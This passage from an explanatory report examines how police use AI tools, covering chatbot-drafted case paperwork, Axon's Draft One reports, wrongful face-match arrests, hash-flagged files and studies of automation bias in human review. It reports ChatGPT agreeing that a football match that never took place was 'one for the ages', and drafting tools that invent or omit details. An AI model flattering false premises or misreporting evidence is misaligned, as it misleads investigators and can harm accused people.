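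According to Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, the officer is a detective, now suspended, who allegedly told a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. As of October, several rape convictions were under review, the investigation was continuing and there were no charges. A review doesn't mean that a conviction was wrong, since other evidence may support it.

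The IOPC is also investigating a Derbyshire detective's use of Copilot, reportedly to keep records of decisions in cases. This is separate from the allegation that an officer created evidence. Using an AI assistant only to tidy up notes could break a force's rules without changing what the notes mean. It could be more serious if the software supplied reasons the detective didn't have at the time, because a decision record is supposed to show what the detective was thinking when they made the decision.

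### Telling an error from an instruction

In the criminal investigation, it matters whether a tool made a mistake or a person directed it to produce false material. Perverting the course of justice requires intent, so an officer who carelessly passed on something a chatbot made up would be in a very different legal position from one who had asked for it.

People can steer a chatbot into a false answer without meaning to deceive anyone. After the West Midlands error became public, LBC asked ChatGPT to agree that the match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, which never took place, had been "one for the ages". ChatGPT replied that it had definitely felt like one of those nights. An officer who already believed that Maccabi's fans were dangerous might, in good faith, ask a question with a similar false assumption built in. The Committee's report doesn't reproduce the West Midlands query,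 so we can't judge from it whether that happened there.

Deliberate steering can produce the same text as an honest error. Suppose that a victim's statement reads "I think it was him, but it was dark". A dishonest detective asks a chatbot for a summary that will persuade a prosecutor to bring charges, and gets "The victim identified the suspect". An honest colleague asks for a one-line summary and gets the same sentence, because the model left out the victim's doubt to save space. A prosecutor who reads the statement will see that the summary is misleading, but analysing the text can't reveal whether the detective intended it to be.

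Suppose Lane's signed report contains the sentence "Joe clenched his fists", but nobody says anything like this on the recording. The sentence could have got there in three ways, and Draft One's records can narrow them down.

| Origin of the sentence | In the first draft? | In the signed report? |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented it | Yes | Yes |
| Lane put it in the notes before the software wrote the draft | Yes | Yes |
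| Lane added it while editing | No | Yes |

If the force hasn't kept the first draft, no one can tell from the signed report alone which of these possibilities is true. If it has, comparing the draft with the report will show whether the sentence was there before Lane started editing. But if it was, the draft can't show whether the model invented the sentence or took it from Lane's notes, because Axon doesn't store the notes. The audit trail would settle this only if it showed that Lane hadn't added any notes.

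Even if Lane wrote the sentence, it may be true. Officers are supposed to add what the microphone missed, and the video might show Joe's fists. The records can help show who wrote the sentence, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is not reliable evidence because, as Thorne points out, it may be generated text rather than a record of what happened. A log of the officer's instructions and the model's replies would be much better evidence. It would let investigators tell a dishonest detective from an honest colleague, provided both used the police system and not a chatbot on their own phones.

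Without such a log, a pattern across several cases may help identify the cause. If one detective's summaries repeatedly omit witnesses' doubts, while colleagues' summaries of similar cases made with the same tool include them, the detective's instructions to the tool are a likely cause. If everyone's summaries omit them, the cause is probably the tool itself, and the force has many more cases to check.

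## What must an officer do to confirm a flagged item?

To confirm a flag, an officer has to find out whether the item is what the software took it for, and whether anything besides the software's output supports it. That takes six steps:

1. Open the original item, not the summary or transcript.
2. Check its hash and its custody record.
3. Read what surrounds it.
4. Seek corroboration from a source the software did not use.
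5. Look for evidence against the flag.
6. Write down every check, including the ones that found nothing.

An officer does the quick checks early. Opening a message takes a minute and often shows that a flag is false, while a bank may take weeks to hand over its records.

### A message about a jacket

Suppose the software flags another message on Owen Reed's phone, sent on the Saturday afternoon after the robbery, and summarizes it as "Reed says he disposed of the jacket worn in the robbery".

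Detective Constable Amin opens the message in the phone data and finds three words, "binned the jacket". The software added the robbery.

The officer compares the hash of the copy she is searching with the one the examiner computed when copying the phone, and reads the custody log back to the arrest. If the hashes match and the log is in order, the flagged message was on the phone when the examiner copied it, but these checks don't show who typed it.

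Next she reads the rest of that day's conversation, and the same two people's chats in other apps. She also checks which time zone the extraction tool uses. Some tools display universal time, which is an hour behind British clocks in summer, so an officer can easily think a message sent just after a robbery was sent before it. Nobody in these chats has mentioned a jacket before, so the message is still suspicious.

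The friend's phone may hold a second copy, but that would only show that the message arrived. The shop's video is more useful, because the tool that flagged the message never used it. The robber in the video wears a dark jacket, which fits, but many men in the town probably own one.

Amin now tries to prove the flag wrong. She looks through Reed's photographs and finds one from Thursday of a pale denim jacket with a burnt sleeve, which would explain why he threw it away. She also tests his claim that he was asleep at a friend's flat. She plays Friday evening's voice notes instead of searching their transcripts, and hears the friend say at 21:38 that Reed is asleep on the sofa. The friend may have been lying, but the robbery hadn't happened yet, so nobody needed an alibi unless the two had planned one.

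Finally, Amin writes down what she opened, what she searched for and why she rejected the flag. Murtuza treats logging every contact between investigators and evidence as part of ordinary forensic practice. Reed's lawyer could also use her notes to see where nobody has looked.

### Why a face match is only a lead

If the culprit isn't in the database that face matching software searches, any top match will be someone else. A system may return nothing when every score falls below a set minimum, but an innocent person who looks enough like the culprit will still score above it. Brooke Lima, a St. Louis public defender, called the software "a search engine that is determined to give you a result" in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

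The St. Louis system searches more than 250,000 police photographs. If one person in 50,000 looks enough like the culprit to produce a false match, a collection of that size will contain about five such people, and a bigger one will contain more. A strong likeness is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a large search than when police already suspected the person for another reason. Similarly, a tampering flag means more on a clip that someone already doubts.

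A high score doesn't confirm a match, because it measures only likeness. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a former guard at a Nevada casino who reported up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%. The casino's security director estimated that about 10% of alerts were false, while the guard estimated nearer 50%.

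Police policies in the United States commonly treat a match as a lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone. But an arrest requires probable cause, which is enough evidence to reasonably believe that the person committed the crime.

Many departments ignored their own policies. The Post identified 75 departments that used face matching, 40 of which shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 23 were detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated the match. Fifteen of those 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The proportion could be higher or lower among departments that kept less detailed records or did not release them. Not all the people arrested were innocent; one, in Florence, Kentucky, pleaded guilty to theft.

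In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States by April 2026. By September, a researcher at the Policing Project, a New York University centre, put the number at 16 or more. Nobody knows the true total, or how it compares with the number of correct arrests, because police rarely disclose that they used the software. The software has also helped solve serious cases. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, investigators combined its matches with phone location data and social media posts and obtained more than 1,200 convictions.

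### What officers left unchecked

In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. An officer arrested Killinger even though the name on his driving licence was different from the banned man's. A detective later watched body-camera footage of the banned man and saw that he wasn't Killinger. According to court records cited by Biometric Update, someone then ordered her not to write a report saying the arrest was wrongful. Killinger is suing the city.

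A poor image can make a software match unreliable. Christopher Gatlin spent well over a year in jail after St. Louis detectives searched with a blurred still of a man who had attacked a security guard. The camera had filmed the man from above, and he wore a hood and a medical mask, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*. The system's manual warned that searches needed a high-quality image.

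Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail after a facial recognition match linked her to bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports her claim, made in a lawsuit, that police searched with the photograph on a fake identity card instead of the surveillance footage. Even a perfect match to that photograph would identify only the person pictured on the card, who may not be the thief. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo officials have admitted errors in the investigation.

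In two other cases the software identified the right face and police still arrested an innocent man. In one, police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent cheque for $36,000, but a Miami bank's investigator sent them the wrong clip, which showed Jason Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. The Post reports that police never checked the time of the transaction or Vernau's bank accounts.

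The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes how Jacksonville deputies accused Nick, a supermarket manager, of soliciting a child online. An impersonator had taken Nick's photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer. Better face matching would not have helped Nick or the man in the fraud case, because the picture couldn't show who had sent the messages or which transaction was fraudulent.

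Several police forces can also rely on the same unconfirmed match. A bank investigator examining frauds in Maryland emailed a picture of the suspect to a national mailing list, and an unidentified member ran a face search and replied with the name Kimberlee Williams. Three counties charged her on the basis of that one search. Yu and Wessler report that two of them had heard only that someone had "recognised" her, and that detectives did no more than compare the photographs themselves. The Washington Post's *‘That wasn’t me’* reports that an officer told her "It's very obvious it's you". Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail.

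Evidence against a match is often easy to find. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025, although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, did look for such evidence in the case of Robert Dillon, whom they accused of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. A search of number-plate records found no sign of his car near the restaurant. An employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours away and said he had never visited the city. According to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police withheld all this from the court when they applied for a warrant, so the judge could not weigh it against the flag.

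### Why a line-up built around the match is not independent

After a match, police often show a witness the suspect's photograph among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. This is a reasonable test if the suspicion came from, say, a fingerprint. Someone who innocently left a fingerprint at the scene has no particular reason to look like the culprit, so if the witness picks out the suspect, that is new evidence.

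Face matching software selects candidates because they look like the culprit. If the candidate is innocent, the line-up contains a lookalike and five people who resemble the culprit less. A witness who remembers the culprit's face well may pick the lookalike for that reason. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post. The usual way of choosing fillers makes this worse. According to the ACLU's lawsuit for Dillon, quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), police pick fillers who resemble the candidate, not the culprit.

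A second witness adds less than one might expect. If two witnesses remembered nothing and guessed separately among six photographs, both would choose an innocent suspect one time in 36:

1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36

If the suspect is a close lookalike, two witnesses may both choose him almost every time. Two witnesses picked Dillon, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. In Jalil Richardson's case, police also showed a line-up to the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson's timesheets placed him at work in North Carolina, and he spent 86 days in custody. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the known wrongful arrests to line-ups that followed a face match.

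In Gatlin's case, officers made an already weak line-up worse. The victim had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged him to think about complexion and to picture the men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint. A judge who watched the body-camera recording threw out the identification.

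An officer who compares the two photographs has the same problem as the witness. A trained examiner in Michigan went through hundreds of candidates from the state's software and picked out Robert Williams, whose lips, cheeks and facial hair seemed to match well. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 for a watch theft he hadn't committed.

### What Detroit agreed to, and what judges have said since

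Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing to new rules. Its police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match, or on a match plus a line-up that followed from it. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime, even before they put that person in a line-up. The city also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which police used face matching to obtain a warrant.

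The settlement binds only Detroit, and it came after Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief in her lawsuit that a witness identification based on a face search is inherently suggestive. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the judge called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the suit against the officer.

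A Kentucky case had the opposite outcome in November 2026. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence. A detective ran his picture through face-matching software, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under a different name. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective swore he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. Osorio spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

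Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, ruling that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and arrests, does not let a detective leave the assessment of probable cause to AI. He wrote that face matching is probably more reliable than a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, but that trusting either without question is much the same in principle. An officer may have better reason to accept an FBI record unchecked than a face match, he added. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) notes that the detective denies wrongdoing. The judge had to assume at this stage that Osorio's account was true, so later evidence could change the result.

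Part of the complaint is that the detective hid the source of the identification. Meredith saw good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant knowing all the facts. Courts don't always penalize this kind of concealment. In Ohio, a trial judge excluded evidence after a detective concealed a face search, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert*. Fan (2025), in the Minnesota Law Review, argues for notice and disclosure before trial so that defendants can challenge such identifications. A defendant who doesn't know about the search has no reason to ask how many other candidates the software returned.

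### When opening the file is itself a search

The law sometimes restricts even the first step of confirmation, which is opening the original file. American technology companies scan uploads for known images of child sexual abuse by comparing hashes. They report matches to a national clearing house, which passes them to the police. Some systems look for exact copies. Others, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, use a hash that barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so they catch altered copies but can occasionally match a different image. With either type of system, the company may send its report before anyone has opened the file.

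The Fourth Amendment restricts the police but not private companies. If a company has already searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant as long as they don't go beyond it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) to a parcel that a courier's staff had opened. Appeals courts disagree about whether comparing a file's hash counts as looking inside the file.

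Two federal appeals courts have let police open a flagged file without a warrant: the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020). They reasoned that a match makes the contents virtually certain, so an officer who opens the file learns almost nothing new. In *Miller*, the defendant did not contest the finding that Google's matching was highly reliable.

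The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), holding that an agent had needed a warrant to open four email attachments that Google had reported. No Google employee had opened them, and Google's report gave only a general category for the images. The agent learned what they showed by opening them, then used that description to obtain search warrants. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit also held that police had needed a warrant, but it let the prosecution use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

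The courts disagree partly over how much it matters that someone once looked at a picture with the same hash and judged it to be abuse. If the hash identifies exact copies, the flagged file contains the same picture, which favours the reasoning in *Miller*. The Ninth Circuit answered that looking at one person's file doesn't entitle the police to open another person's. Its position also has practical support, since an officer can't tell whether the original classification was right without seeing the image.

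An officer should therefore read the company's report to find out whether an employee viewed the file. If nobody did, the officer can avoid the dispute by applying for a warrant, and the hash match can support the application. The officer must still establish who uploaded the file, because a hash identifies only the picture.

### Checking what the software did not flag

All six steps begin with a flag, so an officer who follows them will not find items the software missed. The officer can check for missed items by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones.

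Suppose that a tool leaves 100,000 items unflagged. An officer reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and none is relevant. If 1% of the unflagged items were relevant, each one drawn would have a 99% chance of being irrelevant, and the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant ones in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The officer can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than 1% are relevant. But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 items. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives this upper limit quickly, so an officer who wanted to bring it down to 100 items would have to read about 3,000 and find nothing.

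Sampling is a good way to discover that a tool is missing a lot, but it is unlikely to find one decisive item. If a single voice note among the 100,000 would clear the suspect, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. An officer can improve the odds by sampling most heavily where the tool is weakest, for instance by playing every voice note with loud background noise.

The sample also says nothing about records that police never collected, such as the erased message from Reed's friend.

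### Which checks need a person

Software could take over much of this work. It can already compare hashes, and it could show each flagged message with the conversation around it, convert the times to one zone, draw the random sample and log every check. A good model could also look for evidence against its own flags, such as the fact that a suspect lives 300 miles away. The investigators Nowack and colleagues interviewed put accuracy before speed, and one wanted a tool to show when its results were uncertain. They might well accept a slower tool that did these checks before flagging anything.

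Other checks, such as getting the bank's records or searching a flat, depend on legal powers. Even if the idea comes from a model, an officer has to apply for the warrant and a judge has to grant it. Automatic checks could break the law. Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search* describes *United States v. Kyle*, a 2026 case in which a deputy in Oklahoma searched about a month of number-plate records for a rental car. The search returned more than 50 locations, and a federal judge ruled that the deputy had needed a warrant. If other courts agree, a tool that pulled a month of plate records for everyone it flagged could carry out an unlawful search each time.

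Courts also need a person who can swear to the facts and answer questions about them. In November 2026, ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* reported on an Arizona trooper who had arrested a man for drink-driving. The trooper's statement described the smell of alcohol and a failed eye test, and ended with a notice that Truleo's AI had helped to write it. According to the notice, every fact came from the officer's own account, but the court didn't have that account. The court commissioner couldn't tell which observations the trooper had written and which the software had, so he couldn't determine probable cause and released the suspect. Prosecutors later charged the man.

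## How often do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Reviewers missed a large share of the machine's errors in most experiments that measured this, but nobody has a reliable figure for police officers at work. The main cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook anything missing from it. There is little evidence from real investigations. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, found that researchers had paid far more attention to collecting and analysing material than to verifying it. The best measurements come from aviation and fingerprint work.

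### When the aid fails to give a warning

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flight experiment with 80 students. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but told them the gauges and map were always right.

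The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students who had only the instruments missed 0.18:

(6 − 2.44) ÷ 6 = 59% caught with the aid

(6 − 0.18) ÷ 6 = 97% caught without it

Both groups had the same instruments and the same events, so the most likely explanation is that people with an aid watched the gauges less closely. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

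Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulator test in which nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the five other indicators they could have checked did not support the warning. Afterwards, they said that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

The aid was usually right, so it still improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. A police search tool could have the same mixed effect. Officers might find more relevant messages in total but be less likely to notice an important one that the tool didn't flag, such as a message that gives the suspect an alibi.

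The students in the experiment had ten seconds to notice a gauge, while a detective may have days to read a message. But the students could see all four gauges at once, which nobody can do with 40,000 phone items. The 97% therefore shows what people can do when the task is small and everything is in view, and a detective searching a phone without software would probably do much worse.

### Candidates in a ranked list

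In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) came much closer to real police work by adding test material to the routine casework of 23 qualified fingerprint examiners, who didn't know they were in a study. For each mark, the examiner received a list of 10 or 20 candidate prints, like those a fingerprint database returns, and had to reach a conclusion on every one. The researchers placed the true match near the top of some lists and near the bottom of others, and left it out of most. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons.

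A print's place in the computer's list influenced the examiners, so they were not judging purely on its ridges. When they identified the wrong print, it was more likely to come from the top of the list, even if the true match was further down. The position of the true match also affected their decisions, especially when they compared prints quickly. Changing the computer's similarity scores had no such effect.

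In ordinary casework the top candidate is the most likely match, so it makes sense to examine it first. Examiners go wrong when they judge the top print more leniently or rush through the rest. The study used only medium- and low-quality marks, which leave more room for judgement, so the effect is probably smaller for clear prints.

Face matching is harder to study this way because many of the people who check matches are ordinary detectives. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, a 2025 experiment, volunteers compared a culprit's face with three candidates that software had supposedly found. None of the three was the culprit. In one task, the researchers gave each candidate a random confidence score, and in another they added random biographical details, some of which suggested guilt. Volunteers thought the candidate with the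 high score or the incriminating detail looked most like the culprit. They also misidentified the candidate with the incriminating detail as the culprit most often.

The scores swayed these untrained volunteers but not the fingerprint examiners. Expertise may explain the difference, though the tasks also differed in other ways. The experiment is worryingly similar to police work, where a face match often comes with a name and a criminal record. It can't show how often a high score leads people to the right person, because the right person was never among the candidates.

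A reviewer can also make a good system's results worse. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), participants compared pairs of faces while seeing the output of a system that got every pair right. No participant equalled the system's accuracy, so each must have disagreed with it at least once. Those who saw only "match" or "no match", without a score, leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A police force therefore can't assume that adding a reviewer makes the result more accurate. This is still a weak argument for removing the reviewer, because no face matching system is always right about blurred security footage.

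### What a supervisor can see in a report

In a study by Adams et al., 92 police supervisors had to guess which reports had been written with Axon's Draft One. They had an average of almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, but guessed no better than chance. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, yet approved about 22% of reports whether or not AI had helped to write them.

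The evidence for lower accuracy is only moderately strong. The supervisors' overall quality scores showed no reliable difference, although all six separate ratings were lower for the AI-assisted reports. If there were really no difference, and the six ratings were independent, the chance that all six would point the same way is

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32

or about 3%. The true chance is higher, because a supervisor who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on several counts at once.

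A supervisor needs to know whether a report is true, regardless of who wrote it, and may not be able to tell by reading it carefully. For instance, Joe's false admission that he pushed Carl reads well, and even fifty years' experience wouldn't help a supervisor spot it.

An officer who was at the scene has an advantage in reviewing an AI draft, but may not remember everything. A police sergeant in Oklahoma City told Fortune (2024) that a draft was "100% accurate". It included a detail he didn't remember hearing, another officer's mention of the colour of a car. The software may well have been right, but the sergeant would have had to play the recording to check. People can also remember things that didn't happen. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions after a simulated flight tended to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been present.

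Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warns in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) that an officer may check the first few drafts in detail and then relax after dozens of accurate ones. He offers no measurements, but the students in the flight experiment behaved similarly. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors.

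More reliable software can reduce the number of errors in final reports while making reviewers less likely to catch each one. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 10 out of 100 reports and officers catch 60% of these errors, so four get through. If a better tool makes a serious error in only one report out of 100, but officers have grown so trusting that they catch only 20% of errors, an average of 0.8 gets through. The officer's signature is then much weaker evidence that anyone checked the report.

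### Planting errors for officers to find

An officer who deletes one of Axon's planted errors, such as the one about trained squirrels running a spy network, has shown only that they read that sentence. They can tell it is false without the recording or any memory of the incident, and an officer in a hurry could skim the draft for the planted error and read nothing else.

Believable errors would make a better test. In one draft out of fifty, the software might change a car from blue to green or drop the "not" from a denial. It would record whether the officer corrected the error, then restore the original words before anyone filed the report. If an officer caught 12 errors out of 20, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be between about 36% and 81%. A whole department would soon collect enough results for a useful average.

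A force would have to be very careful with this, because if the software failed to restore the original words, the police themselves would have put a false statement into a criminal case. The test would also cover only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, and testing officers with altered words would show little about whether they notice omissions. But Dror and Wertheim's study shows that researchers can test people without their knowledge during routine casework, and a force could do the same with face matches by adding pictures of people known to be innocent.

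### Green's objection to relying on review

Ben Green, an American scholar of government technology, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies expect. In his view, the promise of human review still makes flawed tools seem acceptable, so agencies adopt them without fixing the flaws. When a tool makes an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

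Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to justify using the tool at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

The history of face matching in the United States fits this argument. Under police policies, a match was only a lead, which made the software sound safe, but many departments arrested people without corroborating the match. Some prosecutors have already refused to rely on human review. Police1 reports that the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police in September 2024 that it would not accept AI-assisted report narratives, partly because officers might overlook errors when checking them.

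A defender of human review can reply that these failures came from bad review, and that people and software can do well together under the right conditions. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with help from AI, although almost half of the remaining mistakes came from automation bias. Banning a tool also has a drawback, because people working alone make errors too, as the unaided students did.

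This reply rebuts the claim that human review is useless, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. A police force still has to show that its own officers work under the right conditions, and several of the usual remedies are weak.

### Which conditions help?

Reviewers' **workload** affects their accuracy, and a force can control it fairly easily. In the experiments reported in *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, both experienced reviewers and beginners made more false identifications and found the right face less often with lists of 100 candidate faces than with shorter lists. Reviewers who found the right face usually did so quickly, and the others tended to end up guessing. A force could therefore shorten the lists and tell reviewers to stop when they have no clear answer, although the right face may then be in the part of the list that nobody sees.

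**Training** helps with one kind of error, following a machine's wrong instructions. In a second flight experiment, Skitka's team taught some of the 144 students about automation bias and how to guard against it. These students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had only the normal training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one clearly helped. None of the methods reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026) recommends training police about bias. On this evidence, such training could make Detective Constable Amin more sceptical of a flagged message without making her more likely to find the voice note that the software missed.

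Reminding people that they are responsible seems to do little. Pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues' attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect. BrainFacts reports a similar result from research on hiring, where telling people the final decision was theirs didn't reduce their reliance on the software. Giving them several separate ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did help. A statement above an officer's signature may settle who is to blame for a false report, but it probably won't lead many officers to check more carefully.

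Feedback should help, though the evidence here is indirect. The people who compared faces alongside a perfect system had little idea how well they were doing. A detective who misses a voice note is in the same position, because usually nobody finds the note. The students in the first flight experiment got feedback on two practice runs and still missed many unannounced events, but that is very different from learning every month which errors you let through. Planting believable errors would make monthly feedback possible.

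Some fingerprint research supports having examiners **judge the evidence before seeing the machine's answer**. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether a mark from a crime scene was good enough to use. Examiners were more inclined to accept the mark when they saw it beside a print from a different person than when they saw it alone, even if the mark was very poor. If examiners record their judgement of the mark before seeing the machine's candidate prints, any later change to that judgement will be visible. The study doesn't show how many wrong identifications this would prevent.

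Police can apply the same idea to reports. In Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist Ian Adams, a former officer, suggests that officers write an outline or dictate notes, let the software shape them, and then edit every sentence. He expects officers to remember an incident better if they have written about it themselves. They would also have their own account to compare with the draft. In a phone search, Amin can't form her own view of 40,000 items first, but before she sees what the software has flagged, she can write down what would clear Owen Reed, such as a message about where he slept.

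**A second reviewer** helps only if the two people work independently. If each misses 40% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% get past both, but if the second reviewer simply trusts the first, 40% still get through. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students working in pairs missed unannounced events as often as students working alone, and were just as likely to follow wrong instructions. Each pair shared one task, and one member also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the result is evidence against shared monitoring but not against a separate check.

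To make a separate check, the second officer would need the original evidence and shouldn't know what the software or the first officer had concluded. Both officers might still miss the same errors, because a garbled recording is hard for anyone to understand. The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for some biometric identifications, but many forces would struggle to apply such a rule widely. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, about three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers.

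### How much time is left to save?

Nearly all the conditions that improve review also take time, and saving time is the main reason police buy these tools. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) measured the time saved in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. About half used Draft One and the rest wrote reports as usual. The researchers timed 755 reports using the police records system, which logged when an officer opened and submitted each one.

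The researchers found no significant difference in how long reports took with and without AI. A few reports stayed open for so long that they distorted the average, so the researchers also ran the analysis without the longest 5%. Reports then took about 47 minutes without AI and about three minutes longer with it. The margin of error runs from about four minutes faster with AI to about ten minutes slower. An officer quoted in Axon's publicity had claimed a saving of 82%, which would have been about 39 minutes.

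The trial doesn't show whether officers spent the saved time carefully correcting the drafts, because the researchers didn't time the checking separately. They suggest that many officers already used templates for common incidents, and that much of the work consists of entering details of people and property, which Draft One doesn't do. Adams warned KQED that the result concerned "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". The trial took place in 2024, and newer software may do better. Manchester decided not to buy the product.

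Officers' impressions are a poor guide to how much time these tools save. In a survey of the Manchester officers after the trial, 48% of those who had used the tool said it saved them time (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, *Writing at the speed of hype*, 2025). Users of another drafting system estimated that it saved them 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual writing time, according to *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by its developers. That estimate is not equivalent to a result from a timed trial.

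Results were worse at a British force, Hertfordshire police, which tried software that turned video interviews with domestic abuse victims into written witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the first version's statements were harder to read than the ones officers wrote. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, says the evaluation found an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident.

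The Oklahoma City sergeant's experience shows how checking a draft can use up the time it saves. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes on the report, and the software wrote a draft in eight seconds. If he only reads the draft, he saves most of that time, but nobody has checked the colour of the car against the recording. If he plays all of an hour-long recording, he spends longer than he would have writing the report himself.

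He could compromise by checking only the sentences that matter most, such as admissions, identifications and descriptions of force. This would be quick if the software linked each sentence to the moment in the recording it came from. Those links would help him catch a false admission, but they wouldn't help him find anything the draft had left out.

The calculation is different for a tool that searches evidence. If software picks out three hours from 800 hours of video, an officer can watch all three and still save nearly all the viewing time, but watching the other 797 would wipe out that saving. Police therefore usually have time to check what the software flags, but not everything it passes over.

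## What do the rules in force require of the human reviewer?

Most of the rules in force require a person to take part in a decision or sign a document. Few specify what that person must check the software's output against, and none of the main rules requires a reviewer to confirm that the underlying evidence is unaltered and complete.

The rules differ on who must review the output, what the reviewer must check, what police must keep afterwards, and whether anyone must check that the source records are unaltered and complete.

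How strongly a rule binds police also depends on who made it. Statutes are binding and may give a suspect rights in court. A prosecutor's policy isn't law, but police can't easily ignore it, because they need the prosecutor to take their cases. Professional guidance, including a police force's own policy, binds officers mainly through the threat of discipline.

### The European rule on automated decisions

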